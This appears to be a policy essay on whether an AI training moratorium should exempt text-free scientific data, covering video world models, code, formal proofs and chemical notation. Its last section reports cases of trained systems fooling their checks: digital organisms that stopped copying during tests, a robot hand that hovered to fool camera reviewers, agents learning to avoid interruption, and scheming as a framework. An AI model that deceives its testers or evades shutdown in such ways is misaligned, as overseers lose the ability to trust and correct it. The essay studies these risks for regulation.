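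The researchers gave Dreamer 4 the tasks leading to a diamond in a fixed order, so it didn't work out the route by itself. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 4's predecessor found diamonds by trial and error in the game, without any human recordings. Also in 2023, the Large Vision Model learned from images and video without text, and DeepMind's AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks in simulated worlds.

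### A Go player that learned from pictures

The cleanest experiment used the board game Go. In *VideoWorld*, Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025) turned ten million games on a small board into sequences of pictures and trained a network to predict the next picture. A second, smaller network read the move from the prediction. The system made legal moves 99.7% of the time and earned a rating of 2317, against 2253 for a version of the program KataGo set to the level of a strong human player. That gap implies the system would win about 59% of games between them.

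Much of this skill came from KataGo, which had played about a third of the training games against itself. In the games between humans, the researchers replaced the players' moves with KataGo's choices. A smaller version of the network found the best move only 35% of the time when it learned from the players' original moves, compared with 76% when it learned from the replacements. The experiment therefore shows that video can pass on an expert's planning ability to a network trained without text, but not that a network would develop that ability from ordinary footage.

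It also shows that a dataset's file format is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. A network of the same size, trained on the same games written as lists of moves, reached a rating of 2308. An inspector who looked only at modality would put the two datasets in different categories, although the networks learned almost exactly the same skill from them.

### Where language gets in

Video systems often learn from captions or take written instructions, so their abilities may come partly from language. This is a serious problem for *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, which has the broadest set of results. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it made solved the task. They analysed 18,384 videos. Veo 3 could outline objects, simulate simple physics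 and move a dot through a maze, none of which it had been specifically trained to do. Given ten tries, it solved 78% of small mazes, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%.

Veo 3 follows written instructions, so it must have learned to connect words with video. A language model also rewrites each instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model, not the video generator, probably solved some tasks, such as the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes and a few other important tasks, they found that a separate language model couldn't reliably work out the answer from the picture. The video generator therefore probably solved these tasks itself, but it had still learned with the help of language. When the task was to complete symmetrical patterns, success rates differed by as much as 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings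 of the instruction.

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were less impressed by Veo 3's reasoning. They found it promising over short periods but weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic, and judged such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

The table sorts the systems by how language could have reached them.

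| System | Training data | Possible source of language | Text-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoWorld, playing Go | Pictures of Go boards | None apparent | Yes |
| VideoWorld, controlling robots | Video of simulated robots | A written instruction for each task | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft video and players' actions | Words in the game's menus | Nearly |
| V-JEPA 2, controlling robots | Internet video, then robot video | Signs, labels and titles in the footage | Nearly |
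| Veo 3 | Video and text | Instructions, and a language model that rewrites them | No |

Neither of the systems marked "nearly" used captions. Dreamer 4 received its tasks as code numbers, and V-JEPA 2's robot received its goals as pictures. But V-JEPA 2 drew about a third of its training samples from YouTube tutorials, which often show text on packaging, title cards and computer screens. At the low resolution used for most of its training, only large text such as titles would be legible. None of these studies measured how much a network learns to read this way. It may learn something, since GPT-2 learned some French from the scraps in its training data.

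A strict data-domain test would therefore rule out most internet video, even without captions. Developers could easily delete the soundtrack and use software to blur visible writing, but the footage would still show people. A network trained on enough silent footage of offices could learn a lot about how people behave, what they look at and when they leave a room unattended.

### The companies that expect to do without human text

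David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a reward. Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that no person has made. They say an agent's own experience doesn't run out and becomes more informative as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

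They want rewards to come from measurable results, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels, because an agent that only tries to please human judges can't find strategies the judges don't appreciate. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking. An agent could instead plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions.

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and that it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of the researchers it hired by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead,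 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM", meaning opposed to large language models. If it trained an agent in simulated worlds without text, a rule that exempted all non-linguistic data would exempt a company whose stated goal is the superintelligence a moratorium is meant to prevent.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are a dead end. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that AMI has raised $1.03 billion and that research papers from LeCun's circle in late May found current world models still brittle. In September, AMI's head of world models said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026). LeCun isn't asking for an exemption, and he said he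 isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

The funding shows that capable people take this approach seriously, but neither company has yet shown a general system. The companies also disagree with some of their allies about the data. Sutton, who has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, thinks the real world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. On that view, an agent trained only in simulation would be badly prepared for reality.

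### Why language has been ahead so far

Silver and Sutton supply some of the best evidence against a text-free route to general ability. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning mastered chess, Go, poker and StarCraft in simulators, but that those agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Broad competence came only when developers trained on vast amounts of human writing, which cont
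ains examples of a huge variety of tasks. Most researchers then abandoned the older method for that reason.

Their own plan also involves text. They note that experience can include human conversation, and the agents they describe give health advice, talk with users and help people learn Spanish. Such an agent would fail the data-domain criterion as soon as someone spoke to it during training. The approach would qualify for an exemption only if it used no words at all, and in that form it has so far produced narrow systems.

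VideoWorld suggests one reason for language's lead. A network trained on plain video of the Go games earned a rating of 1998, about 300 points below the one trained on lists of moves. The video spread the same information over many more tokens. Ren and colleagues closed the gap by adding a compact code for how the board would change over the next few moves. People already compress information this way when they write. A sentence such as "the bridge closed because the cables had rusted" gives a cause that might take years of footage to show.

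This argument is about efficiency, so it could weaken as methods improve. The text-free systems are also small. Assran and colleagues' figures imply that their largest video network took about seven years of computing on a single A100 chip. At that chip's top speed, this would be 7×10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An exemption matters only for runs above the limit, and nobody has published results for a text-free video model trained with that much compute. It would be rash to permit one on the grounds that much smaller models are narrow.

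A general agent without language seems possible in principle, since apes learn a great deal by watching and never read. It is less clear whether such an agent could outwit people who can read. But wrongly exempting video could defeat the purpose of the moratorium, and science would lose little if everyday footage stayed off the list of exempt training data.

### Can a law define scientific data?

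An exemption for all non-linguistic data is therefore too broad. The obvious fix is to exempt only data that are both non-linguistic and scientific, but drafters would then have to define "scientific".

A definition of exempt data based on purpose would be easy to satisfy, because almost any company could describe its work as research. Silver and Sutton's examples include an agent that looks for new materials. A definition based on instruments would also fail, because the same camera can record a galaxy or a kitchen. Defining the data by what they show is more practical. A statute could list molecules, cells, tissues, the atmosphere, the oceans and the sky, and exclude recordings of people's behaviour, of tools in use and of computer screens. Microscope video of dividing cells would qualify, but video of surgery, though medical, would not, because it shows skilled people carrying out a plan.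 A hospital that wanted to train a very large model on surgical video would need an individual permit.

An exemption that allowed all silent video and forbade only data about actions would fail, because the results from V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 show that a model trained on video needs little action data. The 62 hours of robot data used for V-JEPA 2 came to less than 0.01% of the video that Assran and colleagues started with. Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of players' actions nearly as well when it had the actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video as when it had them all. A company could therefore do almost all of the training under the exemption and add the actions later in a run small enough to fall under most limits.

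A physics simulator can't go on or off the list as a whole, because the same software may serve different purposes. Consider three uses:

- A weather laboratory trains a model on stored simulations of the atmosphere. This should qualify. Standard weather records already combine measurements with the output of a physical model, so a ban on simulated data would exclude the forecasters whom the exemption is meant to protect.
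- A robotics company uses simulated gravity and friction to teach a robot to work in thousands of virtual kitchens. The physics may be accurate, but the data show tools and everyday tasks, so the content list excludes them.
- A materials company lets an agent propose alloys and rewards it according to their simulated strength. The data describe only metals, so the content list would allow them.

The alloy agent is the hard case because it learns by pursuing a goal. Silver and Sutton cite the hypothesis that even a single reward, pursued well enough, could produce broad intelligence, since a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. An alloy simulator isn't very complex, and agents that mastered far more complex games stayed narrow. Still, an automatic exemption shouldn't depend on an official's opinion of how complex a simulator is.

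The exemption could therefore have a second condition, that the model learns only from stored data and chooses no actions during training. Inspectors could check this in the training code, which the draft treaty already requires developers in its middle band to hand over. The alloy company and researchers who train agents to control fusion reactors could still apply for permits. They would have to explain what their agents can do and are rewarded for, while the weather laboratory would only have to show its data and code.

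## Code, formal mathematics, chemical notation and other borderline data

Weather files have column headings such as "temperature" and "wind speed", but a forecasting model usually receives only the numbers below them, so an inspector can ignore the headings. Program code, formal proofs, chemical names and medical labels are harder to judge because the model learns from the words in them. A strict rule would forbid all words, as well as codes that stand for descriptions people wrote. A lenient rule would forbid only free text and allow words that belong to a notation or a fixed list of labels.

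### How much English there is in code

Here is a short program in the language Python:

```
# Don't remind customers who have complained twice
def should_remind(customer):
    return customer.days_overdue > 30 and customer.complaints < 2
```

The first line is a comment, which the computer ignores. The programmer chose the names in the other two lines, and the program would run the same with different ones. A model that learns to predict files like this will learn that customers owe money and complain, and that a business may hold back to avoid annoying them.

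Real code collections contain far more prose. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023 with 15.5 billion weights, was trained on a trillion tokens of programs and related files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that roughly 20% of those tokens were natural language, mostly documentation and discussions of bugs. That is about 200 billion tokens, not counting comments inside programs, and over a third of the total used to train each *Deep Ignorance* language model. The developers treated the presence of two or more people in a discussion as a sign of quality when choosing which discussions to keep. They also paid 1,399 people to look for personal information in 12,000 code files, many of which were chosen because they were likely to contain some. These workers found 22,950 items, including names, email addresses and passwords, though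 some were only placeholders.

The code model StarCoder could act as a technical assistant when suitably prompted, even though it wasn't trained to follow instructions. Its base version scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects (guessing would earn 25%), while Meta's LLaMA-13B, a general language model of similar size, scored 46.9%. StarCoder took about 9×10^22 FLOP to train by the rule of thumb, so it would not have needed an exemption under a limit of 10^24. But if a law listed code as a non-linguistic domain, a company could train a much larger model of this kind, which would probably be a decent chatbot.

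### What code adds to reasoning

Many developers believe that code makes language models better at reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). They assembled 10 trillion tokens of training data, removed the comments from standalone programs to separate the programs from explanations, and trained models with and without those programs. Both versions of the data kept mixed material, such as web pages that explain a calculation and include the code for it. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those without the programs were trained on more of everything else.

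Training on the programs made the models much better at programming but worse at mathematics, by 14% on average and by 47% on a set of olympiad problems. Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies found a general benefit partly because they had counted mixed material, and even web-page markup, as code. But Zhao and colleagues compared programs with additional text, so a regulator can't use their results to estimate how much reasoning a model would learn from programs alone.

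*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that, among models with a billion weights, those trained on a larger share of code did worse at physical reasoning but somewhat better on tests of social reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that code teaches a model nothing about people, but it is only a correlation, and the paper warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

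If Zhao and colleagues are right, filtering out natural language would remove the explanations, which seem to help general reasoning most, and leave the programs, which teach programming. People who fear loss of control would want the reverse, because a model that programs well can give a computer orders without using English.

### What is left after stripping

Software can delete comments and replace names automatically. The example then becomes:

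```
def f(a):
    return a.b > 30 and a.c < 2
```

The result no longer refers to customers and only compares two numbers. A whole program is harder to strip because it has to use the programming language's own commands. It also has to call the operating system's functions by their real names to delete a file or open a network connection. If developers replaced those names too, the program would no longer run. A model can therefore still learn from stripped code what computers can be told to do.

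Automatic renaming also misses some names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) prints a sample that it labels "fully obfuscated", with meaningless names and useless extra steps. One variable is still named "coefficient", which reveals much of what the program calculates.

Language models rely on the names in code more than one might expect. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did. A model asked to summarise a renamed program described it line by line and no longer explained its purpose. On a set of problems where names should hardly matter, a model's first-attempt accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. Part of the models' apparent understanding of programs is evidently an understanding of English. Most of the ability survived, but these models had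 learned from ordinary code and text, and none of these studies trained a model on stripped code alone.

Stripping is also partly reversible. *DOBF* (2021) trained a model to restore missing names, and it recovered 45.6% of them, but only because it had learned from programs that still had their names. A model trained on stripped code would learn patterns without the words that describe them, so a later stage of language training might attach those words quickly.

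A moratorium should therefore exclude code by name, even stripped code. This would hinder science little, although scientists would have to wait for better coding assistants. Laboratories could still write software to process their data, and protein and weather models don't need to be trained on code.

### Two ways to train a theorem prover

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

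```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P. The second line takes a proof of each and returns them in the opposite order. The only recognisable words are the theorem's name, which is arbitrary, and a few abbreviated commands.

Developers can train provers in very different ways, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof.

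| | AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaProof's network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 151 million | 3 billion |
| Pretraining data | 100 million theorems and proofs generated by a program | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text |
| Proofs written by people | None | About 300,000 examples of proof steps |
| Practice by trial and error | None | On about 80 million formal problems |
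| Result | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, together with a deduction program | 3 of the 5 non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

AlphaGeometry alternates between a conventional program and a language model. The program deduces everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the model suggests an extra point to draw, and the program tries again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The model suggests the midpoint of the third side. Joining it to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, and the program can then finish the proof.

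The deduction program solved 14 of the 30 problems alone, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, and 25 with suggestions from the small model. GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, while the small model had a vocabulary of 757 words and was trained on no human writing. Its training data came from random diagrams, so they contain almost no information about people except that somebody chose the rules. The small model's size and training schedule suggest that it took less than 10^22 FLOP to train.

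A later version solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist would. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that training in a formal geometry notation worked about as well as training in natural language. The notation includes terms such as "perp" for perpendicular and "coll" for points on one line. A strict official might object to these terms, but developers could replace each with a number without losing anything, because the deduction program's rules define what the terms mean.

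AlphaProof depends on language at several stages. Hubert and colleagues call its broad pretraining "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. A model based on Google's Gemini created the practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. At the olympiad, Gemini also proposed hundreds of possible answers for AlphaProof to refute or prove. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as an example of learning from experience, but that learning came after pretraining on a large amount of text.

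AlphaGeometry's model could therefore pass a strict data-domain test, and would also meet a condition that exempt models learn only from stored data. AlphaProof would fail both. Its main practice stage took about 80,000 chip-days, which is over 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged at least a sixth of their top speed. Much of that computation was probably used to search for proofs, so drafters would have to decide whether search during training counts towards the limit.

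### General models have taken the lead

Specialised provers kept improving after AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two systems had each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and others were formalising research results. But even in geometry, where the text-free approach had done best, an agent built on a large language model outperformed AlphaGeometry's successor. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agent solved 44 of the same 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples. The language model's earlier training presumably made up for the small number of examples.

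The most famous result so far came from a general model. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's chatbot Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

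An exemption for text-free provers would therefore preserve something like AlphaGeometry but not the systems behind the best new mathematics. No data rule that still stops chatbots could prevent that loss. A lenient rule that allowed Lean libraries would reduce it, but would also admit a programming language. People use proof languages to verify software as well as theorems, and a model fluent in Lean has learned to program.

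Mathematical data may improve programming even when it contains no programs. When Zhao and colleagues included mathematics in their training mixture, scores rose by 37% on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, but scores fell by 17% on a test of predicting what code does. Their data included explanations in ordinary language, so formal proofs alone might help less. The geometry notation would be safer to exempt because it can describe only points, lines and circles, not instructions for a computer.

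### Molecules as strings and as words

Chemists often write molecules in a notation called SMILES. Vanillin, which gives vanilla most of its flavour, looks like this:

```
COc1cc(C=O)ccc1O
```

C stands for a carbon atom, O for an oxygen atom, and a lowercase c for a carbon atom in a ring. The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and the equals sign stands for a double bond. The string leaves out the hydrogen atoms because software can work out where they go.

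The systematic name of the same molecule is 4-hydroxy-3-methoxybenzaldehyde. "Benzaldehyde" describes the ring with its C=O branch, the prefixes describe the other two groups, and the numbers give their positions. A model could learn these fragments without learning any English grammar. It could learn a little more from the everyday name, vanillin, which connects the molecule to a plant that people grow and eat.

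Even a strict rule could allow SMILES strings. Their nested brackets and paired digits are the sort of pattern that modestly helped some language models trained on it first, but the strings contain no information about people or computers. Training on them would plausibly make a model better at chemistry, which matters more for misuse than for loss of control. A strict rule would exclude systematic chemical names, but little would be lost, because software can convert most of them into SMILES.

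### Words hidden in labels

Biological databases describe what proteins do in phrases such as "heme binding". The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary, also gives each phrase a code, such as GO:0020037 for "heme binding". ESM3's function tokens also represent such descriptions indirectly, but a strict rule would still exclude them. Developers could then train on sequences and structures alone, but users would lose a direct way to ask for a protein with a particular function. That seems a large loss for the sake of removing such harmless labels.

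A hospital might pair a chest scan with this radiology report: "Small opacity in the left lower lobe, new since March. Phoned Dr Lee, who will tell the patient today." The first sentence describes the scan. The second shows that doctors share information and decide when to pass it on, which is the kind of knowledge the data-domain criterion is meant to keep out. Both a strict and a lenient rule would exclude the report, but the lenient rule would let the hospital replace it with three codes for the location, the finding and the change since March.

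Doctors or an existing language model could do the coding, much as MIRI imagined for medical papers. The coding would lose some medical detail, such as the radiologist's confidence, unless the list had a code for it. Under the output-modality criterion, the laboratory could keep the whole report.

The rule also needs separate limits on codes, because a chatbot receives English as a series of code numbers. If the rule allowed any codes in any order, it would allow English. Restricting the number of different codes would not prevent this, since 26 letters are enough to write anything. Drafters could require that the codes come from a published scientific list and that their order be set by the data, such as by position along a protein, rather than chosen by a writer. An inspector could check both requirements without understanding the biology.

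The two rules would treat the main kinds of data as follows:

| Data | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Cost of the strict rule to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Excluded | Allowed without comments | Low: no new large coding assistants |
| Lean proofs | Excluded | Allowed without comments | High for mathematics |
| Machine-generated geometry proofs | Allowed, with numbers for terms | Allowed | Almost none |
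| SMILES strings | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Systematic chemical names | Excluded | Allowed | Low: software can convert most of them |
| Protein function keywords | Excluded | Allowed as codes | Moderate: less control over protein design |
| Radiology reports | Excluded | Only as coded findings | Moderate to high: scans lose their descriptions |

The lenient rule is better for everything except the two programming languages. Drafters could adopt it for scientific labels and notations but exclude any language that can be used to write general-purpose software. That exclusion would cover Lean, so a laboratory wanting to train a large prover on Lean would need an individual permit. The laboratory could offer to restrict the model's output to proofs, which a checker can verify without trusting the model, but inspectors would still have to monitor how well the model was learning to program.

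## Whether a model without language can pursue goals, know its situation or deceive

An exempt model would be most dangerous if it pursued a goal of its own, understood how people supervise it, and misled them about what it was doing. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Small networks that have never processed a word already plan, pursue goals that nobody intended, and bluff. There is much weaker evidence that such a network could know that it is a model or that people can switch it off.

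### A network that plans its moves

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to think ahead, or at least appear to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether one network planned ahead or only acted as if it did. The network learned from a coded map of the board, by trial and error over 250 million moves. It had no separate component for predicting the results of its moves.

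They counted the network as planning only if it formed a sequence of future actions, evaluated the sequence by predicting its consequences, and acted on the result. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. To look for plans, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the products. The probe scores five predictions about each square: the next box to leave it will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. Another probe did the same for the player's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have worked out much of what it was going to do.

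Across the whole board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The network appears to build these routes from both ends at once and to change a route that turns out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

To test whether the routes inside the network affect its moves or are only a by-product, Bush and colleagues edited them. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 more with the same choice for a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the internal numbers along the short path, and the weights for the direction leading along the long path at its start. If the network acts on its plan, it should then take the long path, even though the board is unchanged. As a check, they repeated the edits with random weights.

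| Route that the researchers edited | Took the long way after the edit | Took the long way after a random edit |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without text. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

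The result also complicates Yudkowsky's suggested exception for biology models, which would end when a model began to plan. Bush and colleagues could find the plans because they knew what a Sokoban plan should look like. Nobody knows what a plan would look like inside a protein model, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model doesn't plan.

### Running past the coin

The Sokoban network planned for the goal its developers intended, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that competently pursued a different goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally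 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a changed environment but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something else. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour: that it is maximising some reward, or that it is a device with a fixed way of responding. If the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable than the second does, and the intended reward is still low, the agent has misgeneralised. A machine that always presses "right" would head for the end of a game level but die at the first pit. An agent that gets past new obstacles in every level is easier to explain as trying to reach the end.

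In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. People who fear loss of control expect advanced AI to gather money or computing power in the same way. These agents had presumably just learned to value keys, but they did so without training on any text about greed or ambition.

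The CoinRun problem was fairly easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different training method that produced the intended goal without varying the coin during the original training, although the agent needed further practice in the changed levels. But in a maze game, agents kept heading for one corner until the reward had appeared across quite a large area. All these fixes require developers to know which coincidence the agent might learn to follow, and they may not know this in a more complicated environment.

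### Why training by reward matters

The Sokoban and CoinRun agents learned from rewards. In CoinRun the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the coin, so the training program has to give some of the credit to a jump the agent made much earlier. This favours internal machinery that connects present actions with distant results. The agent can use that machinery to plan for the wrong goal as easily as for the right one.

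A weather model learns by comparing its forecasts with records of what happened. No forecast can change the record, so training can't reward the model for influencing the weather. Likewise, the predictions of a protein model that fills in hidden amino acids don't affect which protein it is given next. Some weather models take their own forecasts as input and are penalized for errors over several steps at once, so an early forecast affects later penalties. The forecasts may then come out too smooth, because a blurred storm usually receives a smaller penalty than a sharp one in the wrong place. This smoothing is a flaw in the forecast, and the model isn't using it to obtain anything.

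This argument is based on how training works. An experiment that trained the same network on the same data in both ways would be better evidence. The argument also has limits, because a model trained only to predict can learn planning from data that planners produced. VideoWorld learned a strong Go program's skill this way, and chatbots learn from people who write about their plans. Data about proteins and clouds doesn't come from planners, so the content of the data matters here.

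People can also turn a predictive model into an agent, either by adding a program that searches for actions with good predicted results or by training the model further with rewards. For example, a laboratory might reward a protein model for designs that another program rates as stable. The most likely failure is a protein that gets a high rating but proves unstable in the test tube, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous to the laboratory. The risk grows if the rewards depend on what people do, or if the agent can act outside the simulator.

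These cases are another reason to require that exempt models choose no actions during training. The rule should also cover actions that a model only simulates. Otherwise a company could train an agent inside the agent's own predictions, as happened with Dreamer 4, and truthfully say that it had used only stored data.

### Bluffs and feints

The best-known examples of deception without language come from games. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes how the poker program Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and scared professional players into folding. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, sent troops towards places it wasn't going to attack to distract its opponent. Players can see only part of the map, so they have to guess what an opponent is doing elsewhere.

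Stratego shows more clearly how such behaviour arises. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. A higher rank captures a lower one, except that the weak Spy can capture the 10, the strongest piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's program DeepNash, which learned only by playing against itself, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. In one match, it used a Scout (rank 2) to chase an 8 as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards a Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 so openly that the opponent took it for a bluff and lost an 8 to it.

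Park and colleagues count behaviour as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs and promotes some outcome other than truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Strategic deception is narrower because it requires causing a false belief in another party because doing so serves a goal. DeepNash's opponent had a false belief about the Scout, but it is less clear that DeepNash moved the Scout because of the effect on the opponent's beliefs.

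There are reasons to doubt that DeepNash deceives its opponents. It doesn't search through possible replies and has no explicit model of its opponent. Its input also includes much of what an opponent could infer about each of its pieces from the moves so far, so the network only had to learn which moves tend to win in such positions. Its designers write that they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience.

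A bluff can work even if the opponent holds no false belief. Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one such bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs exactly that often, an opponent who knows this correctly puts the chance of a bluff at one in three but still has no reason to prefer calling to folding. DeepNash's training aims for a strategy of this kind, one that works even against an opponent who understands it.

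Bluffs and feints are better described as good play in games that reward hiding information. They show that training can produce misleading behaviour without language, but they are weak evidence that a text-free model could deceive its overseers, because poker players expect bluffs and a poker program can only fold, call or raise.

### Playing dead

Two less famous cases are more worrying because the systems misled the people who were checking them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random changes. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each changed version in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

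The test used the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. That helped, but the organisms began to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and can then use the same tasks to copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

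The other case, described by Park and colleagues, involved human reviewers. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when reviewers watching through a camera approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to hold the ball without touching it. Nothing suggests that the network knew about the camera or the reviewers. The hand happened to make a movement that looked like a grasp, and the reviewers' approval reinforced it.

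In both cases, selection produced the deception. The organisms that played dead survived, and they did not need to understand what a test was to do so. A regulator could make the same mistake by letting a laboratory retrain a model until it passed an inspection, since this would favour models that pass for whatever reason. Some inspections should therefore use inputs the developer has never seen, and inspectors should compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

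### What a model could learn about its own situation

A model could deceive its overseers much more flexibly if it understood its situation. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats this understanding as a prerequisite for scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal at odds with its developer's. On this view, a model that fails tests of situational awareness and stealth very likely can't scheme successfully. A protein model would fail any such test written in English, but only because it can't read the questions, so the case for its safety has to rest on whether it could have learned facts about its situation.

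| Fact | How a language model could learn it | How a text-free model could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a model that people trained | Articles about AI, and its own instructions | No plausible source in protein or weather data |
| Somebody is testing it | Published descriptions of tests, and clues in the prompt | Any regular difference between test inputs and normal ones |
| Certain people can stop it | News, company documents and messages from users | At most, that certain events end its run |

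The easiest fact for a text-free model to learn about its situation is whether it is being tested, as Ofria's organisms showed in a crude form. A large protein model might well represent the difference between a standard set of test proteins and the rest of its data. But that difference doesn't help the model, because no reward depends on behaving differently during a test.

An agent needs little knowledge to learn to avoid being stopped. The CoinRun agent dies if it touches lava, so it learns to avoid lava without any idea of death. If engineers often interrupted an agent during training and it lost reward each time, it could learn to avoid whatever usually preceded an interruption. To an observer, this would look like resistance to being shut down, although the agent would know nothing about engineers. Developers can reduce the problem by making sure that interruptions don't lower the agent's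 reward.

To know that it is a model, an AI seems to need a concept of people who build models, and it is hard to see how it could get one from amino acid sequences. Even if a vastly better protein model inferred that somebody had selected the proteins it was trained on, it would still be a large step to infer that a laboratory could switch it off. Training on video of offices would make that step much smaller.

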